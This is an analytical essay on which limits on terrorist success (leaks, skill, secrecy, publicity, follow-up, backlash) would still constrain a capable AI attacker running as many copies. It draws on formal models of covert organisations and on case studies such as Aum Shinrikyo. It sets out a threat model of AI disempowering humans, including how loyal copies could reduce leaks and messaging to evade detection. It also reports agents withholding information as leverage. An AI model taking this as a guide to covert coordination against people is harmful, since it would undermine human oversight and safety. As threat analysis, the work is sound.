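# Which limits on terrorist effectiveness would not bind a capable AI attacker

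## The six limits and how to sort them

Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, that groups or individuals outside government use to pursue political, religious or social goals by frightening people beyond the immediate victims. Terrorists have carried out many thousands of attacks but have rarely achieved their political aims. This failure is often attributed to six limits: a shortage of skilled people, leaks and infiltration, poor operational security (hiding plans, identities and traces from opponents), dependence on publicity, inability to follow up an attack, and a backlash that unites the people under attack.

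That record, sometimes cited as reassurance about AI, suggests that an AI system would probably also fail to break a government by violence only if the causes of failure carry over. A group that collapsed because a frightened member went to the police is weak evidence about an attacker with no frightened members. Better evidence comes from a group that failed because its bombs turned the public toward the government, since the public could turn on an AI system too. The question has seemed less hypothetical since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability.

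Definitions of terrorism differ on whether the attacker must want an audience. The early records of the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, cover force by non-state actors who sought a goal "through fear, coercion, or intimidation". Cook, Klein and Molas (2024), in *Terrorist Exploitation of AI*, add that terrorists mean to send a message to a wider audience. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, point out that destroying humanity would leave nobody to hear the message, so on a strict definition the act might be mass murder and not terrorism. An AI system might likewise attack without wanting to send a message. Whether or not the label fits, it would, like terrorists, be a hidden party attacking a much larger society.

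Not everyone agrees that the record is poor. The political scientist Robert Pape has argued that suicide terrorism grew because terrorists learned that it works, and the lawyer Alan Dershowitz titled a book *Why Terrorism Works*. The Middle East Forum's *The Limits of Terrorism* summarises a reply by Max Abrahms, who thinks such writers generalise from a few famous victories. He found that terrorists achieved about 7 percent of the policy aims he examined.

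Terrorists can also fail at two points. Many attacks do little damage. Gwern's essay *Terrorism Is Not Effective* cites a database of more than 19,000 attacks from 1968 to 2004, of which only about 35 percent injured anyone. Leaks, poor security and a lack of skill partly explain this. Other attacks kill many people but win none of the attackers' demands, and the more likely causes of that failure are publicity, follow-up and backlash.

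### The six limits

Skilled people are scarce in terrorist groups. Technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, according to the news site Breaking Defense (2026). The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers. Its nerve-agent attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people. Peter Bergen treats that as a small number given the cult's resources in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

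Any group risks leaks and infiltration, since any member might talk, defect or already work for the police. In the early 1900s Yevno Azef ran the assassination wing of Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party while the tsar's secret police paid him as an informer. Lone attackers have a similar problem because they disclose their intentions to other people before they act, which researchers call leakage.

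Poor operational security is often due to carelessness. One of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 went back to the rental office to ask for his deposit on the van that had carried the bomb, and the FBI arrested him.

Another limit is terrorists' dependence on publicity. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes terrorism as a violent form of propaganda. Publicity can also get the attacker caught. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for some seventeen years, until he persuaded newspapers to print his manifesto in 1995 and his brother recognised the ideas.

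Follow-up is the ability to exploit one attack by launching more attacks or by taking and holding control. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 but did not take control of any part of the United States. According to CTC Sentinel, the deadliest terrorist attack in the country since then killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The gunman, an American acting alone, was inspired by the Islamic State, but no group had trained him.

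Backlash is the tendency of people under attack to unite. Martin, in *Terrorism*, compares the effect to that of war, when citizens identify with the government and look to it for protection, so the attacker strengthens the state it meant to weaken. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a republican splinter group, killed 29 people with a bomb in the Northern Irish town of Omagh. People on every side, including republicans, condemned the attack, and within weeks the group declared a ceasefire.

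These six may not be the only causes. Gwern argues in *Terrorism is not about Terror* that terrorist groups sabotage themselves because their members are really after company and status. Part of his evidence is that they seldom choose the most harmful methods. This evidence is inconclusive, because a group can also have political reasons to hold back. CSIS notes that even the Islamic State had constituents it would not have wanted to harm in large numbers. But if Gwern is even partly right, some past attackers were half-hearted, and their record would be a poor guide to an attacker that pursued its aim steadily.

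### Two different attackers

Most writing on AI and terrorism concerns the AI-assisted attacker, a person or group that uses AI as a tool and keeps the weaknesses of a human organisation. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin ask, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, whether generative AI offers a step-change in capability, meaning the capability of human terrorists. Byman and Subrahmanian also have human attackers in mind when they predict a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers. They write that attacks often fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics, and that AI cannot remove those constraints or replace the trust and organisation that advanced operations require.

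One of the better-documented cases fits this account. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. CTC Sentinel reports that members of the Islamic State also trained them in person, so they still had to meet and trust other people, with the exposure that involves.

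A capable AI attacker, unlike a person or state that uses AI, is an AI system, usually running as many copies, that plans and carries out attacks for its own aims and not on a human's orders. Cook and colleagues also make this distinction. Four of their five topics cover people and states that use AI, and the last covers AI as an independent entity, which they say could become a source of terror without having any ideology. Byman and Subrahmanian's reassurance does not apply to this attacker, because stress affects the person carrying the weapon, and the trust an operation needs is between people who could betray one another.

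A "capable" AI attacker here is one that has expert skill in most fields, can run many copies of itself at once, and can sustain a plan over a long period. It may still make mistakes, and it may lack laboratories, money or machines to act through. This definition settles part of the argument in advance, since an attacker with expert skill has no shortage of experts. Experiments are needed to find out whether an actual system has an expert's practical skill as well as the book knowledge. The sorting of the limits does not depend on whether such a system would have a motive to attack.

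### Two tests and a third class

The first test is whether a limit would disappear if all the group's members had the same aims and knowledge. If it would, it is an organisational limit, meaning it exists because the attacker consists of people with separate interests, knowledge and fears.

Leaks are the clearest case. RISE, a group in Chicago in the early 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small, enlightened group. Recruits who did not want this told the authorities. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a plot of this kind needs several people, nearly all of whom must want the same terrible thing, and that few belief systems can produce such a group. If all the members shared the same aim, none would have the reason to inform that these recruits had.

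The same goes for much of the trouble that leaders have with loyal members. Economists call it an agency problem when a leader struggles to get subordinates with different aims or information to do what the leader wants. A company can watch its staff and keep files on them, but a secret group that does so creates messages and records that the police can find. This is the security-control trade-off, which the Modern War Institute's *The Terrorist's Dilemma* describes as the choice between staying secure and exercising command. Shapiro's book of the same name, on which that discussion is based, examines whether the tools that groups use to discipline their operatives give governments something to exploit. Al-Qaeda insisted on receipts, which Gwern reasonably reads as a sign that its leaders did not trust their underlings with money. A group whose members all wanted the same thing would have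 less need for such records.

An attacker could have a single set of aims if its members were copies of one mind. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, works through this idea for software copies of human brains. Every copy made from a saved one starts with the same motives and loyalties, which the operator can test exhaustively before putting the copies to work. Copies that care more about a common project than about their own survival can cooperate without laws or contracts, and they lose the fear that restrains humans. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by accepting a retaliation that kills 90 percent of its own inhabitants. People who value their own lives would see that as a disaster, while copies accustomed to deletion and replacement would see a loss that new hardware could make good. The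 economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, identifies a general claim here, that shared values make coordination easier and take few resources to implement, and a narrower one about brain emulations.

Shulman was writing about emulations, and today's AI systems are not emulations, so his argument shows what an attacker with no agency problem would look like but leaves open whether one exists. Even in his account, copies that have different experiences may develop different goals, so he proposes deleting each one after a limited time and starting again from the saved state. Keeping their knowledge in common is even harder, because copies doing different jobs learn different things and have to communicate, and communication leaves traces. Their similarity also creates a risk of correlated failure, because what deceives or disables one copy may do the same to all of them.

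Pooling knowledge makes every member as good as the best one. This helps a group with one chemist and forty untrained members, but it doesn't provide knowledge that no member has.

The second test is whether the limit would remain for any attacker whose opponents survive and can respond. If it would, it is a political limit, which comes from how the people attacked and the onlookers react, whoever the attacker is. Backlash clearly passes this test. In Martin's account, citizens turn to the state because they want protection, and they would want it whatever was attacking them. (They might rally more slowly against an attacker they could not identify, but that is also true of anonymous human attackers.) The loss of supporters is different because it hurts only an attacker that needs supporters, and an AI system might have none.

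Material limits are set by equipment, supplies, money, computing power, access or time. They would bind even if the attackers agreed on everything and nobody responded. Having money and people does not guarantee the other resources. At its height the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet according to CTC Sentinel the mustard agent it produced was weak compared with that of the First World War.

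It is easy to mistake a material limit for a shortage of skill because the two usually occur together. CSIS lists tacit knowledge, laboratories, the acquisition of materials and organisational competence among the obstacles to biological terrorism. Laboratories and materials are material limits, and organisational competence is an organisational one. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from other practitioners, is harder to classify. An AI system might know everything that anyone has written about a procedure and still be unable to do the physical work. It would then need machines, which are a material limit, or human helpers, who bring organisational limits because they can be careless or go to the police.

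A single limit can therefore have parts in different classes, and the need for publicity is the clearest example. Human groups use publicity to attract recruits and donations. That need is largely organisational and might disappear for an attacker that can copy itself, since it would not have to win over new members one at a time, though it would still have to find computers to run the copies on. Groups also use publicity to communicate demands. If an attacker wants a government to release prisoners or withdraw troops, the government has to learn of the demand and believe that the violence will otherwise continue, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system.

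### Coercion and disempowerment

Whether the demanding part matters depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Coercion means using harm, and the threat of more, to make an opponent choose to comply. A kidnapper who wants a ransom, for example, needs the family to pay, and the family will pay only if it expects to get the victim back. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the classic treatment of the subject, says that the opponent must know what the coercer wants, expect more pain after refusing, be able to avoid that pain by giving in, and find complying less bad than the pain.

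That last condition helps explain why small demands sometimes succeed. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* records one such success, in which activists calling themselves Dark Harvest pushed the British government into decontaminating Gruinard Island, at a cost of somewhat more than $688,000 in 1986. A government can afford that, but it is far less likely to give up territory or power.

Disempowerment means removing an opponent's ability to resist, so that its consent is no longer needed. An army that has taken a garrison's weapons and locked the soldiers in their barracks does not have to persuade them. Schelling's term is brute force, which is broader because it also includes seizing a thing or driving someone out. He contrasts it with coercion when describing Palestine in the late 1940s, where Jewish fighters could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to influence somebody's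 decision. Most terrorists have been in that position, and they coerce because they are too weak to do anything else.

An attacker trying to disempower its opponents needs enough strength to overcome them, and as Schelling remarks, how much is enough depends on how much they have. It doesn't need an audience or a credible promise to stop. A bomber with a demand can hope that one attack will be enough, because the government may decide to give in. When the goal is disempowerment, nobody is going to give in, and any opponent who keeps the means to resist can regroup and strike back. Weak follow-up, which is a handicap for someone who coerces, would therefore cause this attacker to fail.

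## Formal models of secret organisations

No real group has members who all share the same aims and knowledge, so it is hard to test on actual terrorists which organisational limits depend on those differences. In a mathematical model, one quantity can represent the disagreement among members, and setting it to zero shows which of the group's problems disappear. Models are useful here mainly because they make clear which assumption a conclusion depends on. They are a poor guide to the size of any effect, since nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

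### Leaders, operatives and messages

*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro 2008) models the security-control trade-off as a game between a leader and an operative. The leader's ideal target is a point θ on a line, which could represent how much violence to use or anything else on which the two might differ. The leader knows θ, but the operative knows only the range in which it lies. If the leader stays silent, the attack succeeds with probability l. If he sends a message about θ, the police may intercept it, so the probability falls to h. The leader loses f if the attack fails. If it succeeds, he loses β for every unit by which it misses θ. The operative would rather hit θ − d, so d measures how far the two disagree.

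Shapiro assumes that the boss knows more than the subordinates, the reverse of what economists usually assume, because subordinates in hiding lose touch with politics and cannot judge how the public will react to an attack. Subordinates also come to want different things from their leaders. Recruits who are good at violence tend to want more of it, and isolated cells begin to value action for its own sake. Even members who have the same facts may disagree. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, ordered one of its regional commands to join the communal fighting in Ambon. The command's members held back for several months because they saw the fighting as a political quarrel between locals and migrants, not a religious war.

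The leader cannot credibly report the exact target whenever d is above zero. If d is 1 and he truthfully reports that the best target is 6, an operative who believes him will attack 5. The leader can foresee this and say 7, the operative can foresee the exaggeration and subtract 2, and so on until the number means nothing. Shapiro uses a result from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, in which lying carries no direct penalty, to show that the leader can still credibly say that θ lies in a certain range. He has no reason to name the next range up, because that would move the attack too far. The ranges get narrower as d shrinks, and when d reaches zero each is a single point, so the operative learns θ exactly and attacks it.

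When the leader and the operative share the same aims, the leader only has to decide whether a message is worth the risk. If he says nothing, the operative attacks the expected value of θ. Silence reduces the leader's expected payoff by βl for each unit between θ and that value, since the miss matters only if the attack succeeds. A message reduces it by (l − h)f because it makes failure more likely. He therefore stays silent when θ lies within (l − h)f/(βl) of its expected value.

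Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so its expected value is 5, and let l = 0.6, f = 3 and β = 1. If a message cuts the chance of success to 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × 3/0.6 = 1. The leader is then silent when θ is between 4 and 6, which happens in 20 percent of cases. If the message cuts the chance only to 0.55, the formula gives 0.25, and he is silent in 5 percent of cases.

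For comparison, suppose the two disagree by d = 0.2 and h is 0.4. In the simplest arrangement that works, the leader has two messages, "low" and "high". He is silent when θ is between 2 and 6, and the operative then attacks 3.8, which is 0.2 below the middle of that range. With a disagreement this small, the leader could do somewhat better by using more and narrower ranges. The table compares these cases with one in which messages carry no risk.

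| Aims | Chance of success after a message (h) | Leader silent | Attacks that succeed | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ by 0.2 | 0.40 | 40% | 48% | 0.9 |
| Shared | 0.40 | 20% | 44% | 0.1 |
| Shared | 0.55 | 5% | 55% | under 0.01 |
| Shared | 0.60 | never | 60% | 0 |

Shared aims cut the average miss from 0.9 to 0.1, but the success rate falls slightly because a leader whose messages are credible has reason to send more of them, and each one increases the risk of exposure. The leader still gains overall because he values the added accuracy more than the lost attacks. Removing the disagreement removes the agency problem but leaves the exposure penalty, l − h, unchanged. Shapiro likewise argues that a leader and an operative with identical preferences may still face the trade-off if the leader knows something the operative needs to hear.

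Loyal copies of an AI system would be in one of the lower three rows, depending on how well their opponents watch the channels the copies use. If defenders guard likely targets, both l and h fall, and if they fall in the same proportion, the leader has no reason to say less. Interception lowers only h, so an attacker, whether human or AI, has to either say less and aim worse or keep talking and fail more often.

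Copies could send fewer messages if they started with the same knowledge. If they were made after the plan existed, they would all have it and would need to tell each other only about later changes. In the example, if the copies already knew that θ was between 4 and 6, no message would be worth sending when h is 0.4.

The right value of β for such an attacker is harder to guess. Groups that depend on popular support lose a lot by hitting the wrong people, so their β is high. An AI system with no supporters to lose might have a much lower β, and at β = 0.2 the leader in the example would never send a message. But an attacker trying to disempower its opponents would have to hit the particular things that let them resist, so a miss could be a serious setback.

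In Shapiro's model, the leader can also punish operatives. The threat works only if the punishment would hurt the operative more than he gains by disobeying, and if the leader would really carry it out. Both conditions are hard to meet underground. David Ervine, once a bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group, told Shapiro that an admiral need not worry about a sailor coming off watch and shooting him, but that Ervine's own leader did. Leaders do best when punishing is possible but not too easy. If it is very easy, the leader dismisses anyone he doubts, so a disloyal operative gains nothing by behaving well. When d is zero, there is nobody to punish, so the problem of discipline is an organisational limit.

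The firmness of the trade-off is open to dispute. Marone (2014), reviewing Shapiro's book, points to the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved to small cells, set up an internal security squad and trained its members to withstand interrogation. It became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro concedes in the book that this seems to contradict his framework, but explains that the group had adopted a new "organizational technology", which he thinks terrorists rarely do. Marone reasonably asks what that technology is and whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro supposes. In the model's terms, the IRA seems to have narrowed the gap between l and h. An AI system might narrow it further, or its opponents might widen it again with better monitoring. The model allows for either.

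### Who talks to whom

A group of more than two people also has to decide which of them should be in contact. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, represented members as points and their contacts as lines, and looked for the pattern that best balances secrecy against efficiency. They score each pattern by multiplying two numbers, as *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains. The first measures how easily information travels, and it equals 1 when everyone is in direct contact and falls as messages have to pass through more people. The second measures secrecy, which can be thought of as the share of members who stay hidden after the police catch one at random and trace each of that member's contacts with a certain probability.

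If ten members all know each other and the police can trace one contact in five, catching one member exposes 1.8 others on average. That leaves 72 percent of the group hidden, and the group's score, which combines secrecy with how well information travels, is 0.72. In a star, where nine members know only the tenth, more of the group stays hidden but information travels less well, and the score is 0.48. If the police can trace four contacts in five, the first group's score falls to 0.18, while the star's is still 0.42. The two patterns score equally when the police can trace half. Lindelauf and colleagues likewise find that the best pattern depends on how likely the police are to detect a contact. When the police are more likely to find the members at the centre than the others, a ring or a wheel does better than a star.

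The members in this model have no motives and never quarrel, steal or inform, yet the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency still arises, so it would arise among copies of an AI too. *Network Externalities and the Structure of Terror Networks* (Enders and Jindapon, 2010) helps to separate out the part of the problem that comes from human motives. It compares a network whose leaders decide how much effort and contact there should be with one whose members decide for themselves. Members who decide for themselves may not choose what is best for the group, and shared aims would solve that problem. But the leaders of a centralised network still have to balance security against communication.

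Enders and Su (2007), in *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure*, consider how terrorists would reorganise once the United States began attacking their networks more directly after September 2001. In their model, terrorists' efforts to make their networks harder to penetrate change the type, complexity and success rate of their attacks. If a complex attack needs more contact between its participants, surveillance that deters contact would limit the complexity of attacks even when every participant is loyal.

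These network models leave out what an AI's copies know from the start. A captured member of a human cell can reveal only what he knows, which is why groups keep their members ignorant of one another. A copy that started with the whole plan could reveal all of it, regardless of whom it had contacted. The attacker could make copies that know less, but it would then have to send them instructions, which would again risk exposure.

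Real networks do not fit the theory neatly. Everton and Cunningham, in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*, report that researchers disagree even about the direction in which secrecy changes a network's structure. Some expect secrecy to make a network sparse and decentralised, while others expect it to make the network dense and centralised, because messages that pass through many people are easier to compromise. Nick Crossley, writing in the magazine of CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that covert networks vary with their strategies and conditions. There is good reason to think that contact is risky for any secret group, but little basis for predicting the group's structure.

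### The arithmetic of leaks

So far the danger has come from outside, through interception and arrest. Members can also give the group away themselves. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon this happens. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the faked moon landing, need an implausible number of people to keep quiet. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, the probability of exposure within t years is

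L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, if they act independently. One minus that is the chance somebody talks, which Grimes treats as a yearly rate of exposure. The exponential turns this rate into a probability over t years. With p = 0.000004, a secret shared by 1,000 people has about a 4 percent chance of coming out within ten years, and one shared by 100,000 people has about a 96 percent chance.

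The formula holds only when N is constant. Grimes first used it for shrinking groups as well, and his graphs showed the probability of past exposure falling as the conspirators died. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by a reader of the journal (nmrqip, 2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for changing numbers with one that adds up the yearly rate over time, and left the formula for constant N unchanged. An AI system might go from a handful of copies to thousands within days, so only the corrected version would apply to it. The formula also caps the yearly rate at one, so even a conspiracy of several million people would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year, which is hard to believe.

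A more serious weakness is the value of p. Grimes estimated it from three scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. PRISM and Tuskegee each gave about 0.000004, while the FBI case gave 0.000245, about sixty times as much. The chance that a secret kept by 1,000 people leaks within ten years is 4 percent with the lower figure and 89 percent with the higher one.

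All three secrets came out, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many other secrets were kept. Using only exposed secrets would make p too high. But Grimes also counted everyone at whole institutions, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, as knowing the secret, which makes p too low. Grimes argues that such generous assumptions more than make up for the bias in his cases, but nobody can check this without a count of the secrets that were kept.

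Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough to expose a secret, since people may ignore or disbelieve it. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

The model fits terrorist groups even less well. For ten people over ten years, p = 0.000004 gives a 0.04 percent chance of exposure, which would make small plots almost perfectly safe from their own members. Recruits informed on RISE, which suggests that small plots are less safe than this. Grimes's conspirators mostly had desk jobs, and he leaves out any effort by outsiders to find the secret. Police look for frightened or disaffected members of terrorist groups and pay them to talk. The direction of the effect still carries over,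 because each extra person makes exposure more likely when people decide independently whether to talk.

### When the members are copies

That result depends mainly on the assumption that disclosures are independent events, which Grimes states openly in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The assumption is a tolerable approximation for people, who each have their own conscience, debts and habits, but a bad one for copies of one AI model. As *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out, game theorists usually assume that separate agents decide separately, but AI agents may use the same module to make their decisions.

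If a group has a hundred members who each have a 1 percent chance of defecting in a given year and decide independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one defects. If the members are copies in identical circumstances, they all make the same decision, so there is a 1 percent chance that all hundred defect and a 99 percent chance that none does. The average number of defectors is one in both cases. A group that a single informer can ruin is therefore much safer with copies, although if they did defect, it would lose every member at once.

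Copies in identical circumstances are an extreme case, however. Some rare situation, perhaps a particular question or a forged document, might reliably lead the model to reveal the plan. One copy might never encounter it, but at least one of a hundred thousand copies doing varied work probably would, so adding copies again raises the risk of exposure, even though they all have the same character. Opponents could also search for such a situation deliberately. Police can't practise an interrogation on a copy of a human suspect, but opponents who obtained the model could test thousands of inputs on it in private and then use whatever worked against all the other copies.

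Copies of an AI can fail together without communicating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that systems with the same models, data, instructions or operating conditions may make the same errors without coordinating. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) calculates how total demand varies when agents compete for a limited resource. If the agents all follow the same rule but make independent random choices, total demand is predictable. But when they reason alike from the same recent history, their choices become positively correlated and total demand swings widely. An attacker's copies could fail in the same way if they all read the same false signal and reacted at once.

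*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines whether AI systems aligned with people would survive and multiply alongside systems that pursue their own ends, and gives a reason to expect all-or-nothing outcomes. When the instances in a lineage choose independently, some can behave in a way that suits normal times and others in a way that suits a shock. When all the instances act together, the lineage cannot hedge like this. Its long-run growth rate is then a straight-line function of how often it chooses alignment, so growth is highest if it either always or never does so. The paper is not about attackers, but its reasoning about hedging also applies to them, since one discovery can expose every copy if they all hide in the same way.

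Making the copies differ could reduce their shared weaknesses, but it may also bring back the agency problem. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a copy with a different initial prompt might have very different goals, and agents that are unsure of one another's intentions will hedge and protect themselves, as people do. In Shapiro's terms, d would then be above zero, and the copies could no longer send each other fully honest messages. Shulman's proposal to keep resetting copies to a saved state would keep their aims aligned but also preserve any weakness they share. An attacker made of copies would therefore have to balance the risk of conflicting goals against the risk of shared weaknesses. Human leaders have less choice because their followers already differ.

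How much the copies could differ before their aims diverged is an empirical question. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues that it is unclear even whether agents will draw a strict line between themselves and others, which makes it uncertain when they will coordinate. We also cannot assume that AI agents will cooperate whenever they have nothing to lose by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined the private reasoning of agents in that position, who could share information without any disadvantage to themselves. Agents running on OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, planned to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3 percent of their thoughts. The figure was zero for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Because models of about the same age differ this much, d has to be measured for each system and cannot be set to zero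 just because the members are machines.

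## Inside accounts of skill, discipline and motive

Armed groups' internal documents show how much their leaders and followers disagree. American forces captured more than a million documents in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere, including strategy papers, accounts, membership lists and family letters, which the US Defense Department keeps in a database called Harmony. These documents, along with interviews of former members and studies of failed weapons programmes, help show which failures came from managing people and which came from the work itself.

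### Orders to kill less

In 2005 the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote to a cell in the city of Ramadi, telling it to stop killing anyone except spies, soldiers and police officers. Otherwise, they warned, "people will start fighting us in the streets". According to Shapiro, they also ordered the commander who received the letter to come to a meeting two days later. To restrain one cell, the leaders had to put an order in writing and make him travel. Either step could have exposed them, and the Americans did get the letter.

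Jemaah Islamiyah lost a refuge in a similar dispute. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Harmony and Disharmony* (2006) describes how the group's leaders decided in October 2003 to develop Poso, a district of the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, as a safe haven and a place to preach. But local members had their own quarrels and attacked Christians there. The attacks drew the government's attention to the area, which made it useless as a haven.

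Money also caused problems within al-Qaeda. Jamal al-Fadl stole from the group, was found out, and approached the American government to save himself and his family. L'Hussein Kherchtou, who belonged to the group's Nairobi cell when it bombed the US embassy there in 1998, testified for the prosecution because he thought his superiors' spending was un-Islamic. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that such problems are inherent, because the most committed members volunteer for the most dangerous work and are killed or captured, gradually leaving the less committed to handle the money. Financial work is also safer. Of 32 financiers and logisticians whom governments removed from the jihadist movement between 2001 and 2003, only one died.

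Leaders tried to keep control by demanding reports. In October 2007 coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar, on Iraq's border with Syria, and found the files of a branch of the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. Shapiro examined 109 of these documents, including 44 signed pledges and 43 reports on staff, equipment and money. Anyone who received funds had to sign for the money and sign again for how he had spent it. A register of fighters recorded their names, when they arrived, what they did and, if they left, why and with whose permission.

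The leaders knew this was dangerous. One memo told local managers to send in their information every week on a flash drive and keep none of it themselves. Yet the paperwork grew. A report from late 2006 covered two months and grouped spending under broad headings, while one from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed every payment.

Gwern sees al-Qaeda's receipts as a sign of mistrust, but Shapiro offers two further explanations. Subordinates learn what their leaders care about from the rules on what to report. And local people had begun to turn against the group in the summer of 2006, so it needed to show them that it was not wasting or stealing money. Shapiro warns that the Sinjar papers are not a random sample, and that some of their bureaucratic tone may come from translators who had worked for large organizations.

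Reports could not settle every disagreement. In early 2004 Noordin Top, who led a violent faction of Jemaah Islamiyah, asked a commander in the group's main military wing for men, money and explosives. The commander refused, saying he understood jihad differently. Shapiro counts at least five splinter groups that the Irish Republican Army has produced since the mid-1970s. Leaders who wanted to punish disobedience had to consider the risk to themselves, as David Ervine's remark about the admiral and the sailor suggests. Ervine also told Shapiro that the Ulster Volunteer Force's leaders left some "very heinous and counterproductive activities" unpunished because they needed to keep their members' support.

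A single expert system that worked only through loyal copies could do without receipts, but in a plan lasting months it would still need records of what had been done and what had gone wrong. Perfect records would make the system a better planner, but an opponent who seized them could learn at least as much as the coalition learned at Sinjar. Encryption would help, although some machine would need to be able to read the records during the plan. The danger of keeping records therefore comes only partly from having to run an organisation.

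### What Aum Shinrikyo's money bought

Aum Shinrikyo had much less trouble with disobedience. About a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the killings and the chemical and biological attacks themselves. Each crime made it harder for them to leave, and in 1989 the cult killed a disillusioned follower who tried to leave. Its weapons programmes are therefore a useful example of poor results despite loyal members and plenty of money.

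*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs these programmes with the help of key insiders. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, says in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the team interviewed cult members in prison, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them closely about biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical programme, which had killed people.

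By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its biological programme alone cost about $10 million over six years, according to a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes. The programme's head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a physician.

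Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made about 450 tonnes of liquid in its attempt to produce one poison. The liquid was harmless. It had no visible effect on the mice that members tested it on, and one member reportedly slipped into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of illness. The cult sprayed it from trucks anyway, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. A second biological agent also failed, but the chemical programme killed people on several occasions, including in the Tokyo subway.

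The cult's biological programme struggled partly because it lacked expertise. Its head had studied viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which he was trying to grow. Danzig said at the launch of the study that such work needs a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought trained people could rely more on written instructions in chemistry, which may help explain why the cult did better there.

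Bad management added to the cult's problems. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, changed direction on a whim, and his followers became fascinated by ideas from science fiction, such as guns that would atomise human bodies and mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Several of them went to an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. The cult began mass production in its biological work without evidence that its product was dangerous. When the attacks failed, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

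Secrecy also slowed the cult's work and lowered its quality. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace its purchases. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders for buying land fraudulently. The cult then expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police did not know about them. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992. An AI system in hiding could make the same mistake, because it too would have to guess what its opponents knew.

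The cult's equipment was also crude and largely homemade, and Bleek regards spreading an agent effectively as a separate difficulty from obtaining one. He thinks the cult would have failed even if it had solved some of its problems. If it had started with a dangerous organism, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had managed that, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it.

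Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation thinks that the cult could have done far more damage if it had been less crazy, and that only luck and its strange internal dynamics prevented this (*A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism*, Security Debrief, 2011). The chemical attacks partly support this view, since they show that the cult could turn money and training into a working weapon. His case is weaker for the biological programme, which faced several independent obstacles.

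A competent expert system would probably not have searched for earthquake machines, and it would have stopped to find out what was wrong when the mice stayed healthy. Avoiding such mismanagement could matter a great deal, because Bleek thinks the cult's bungling harmed its biological programme as much as the difficulty of the task did. But better management would not supply better equipment, a safe way to buy materials or people with hands-on experience.

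### Knowledge that nobody writes down

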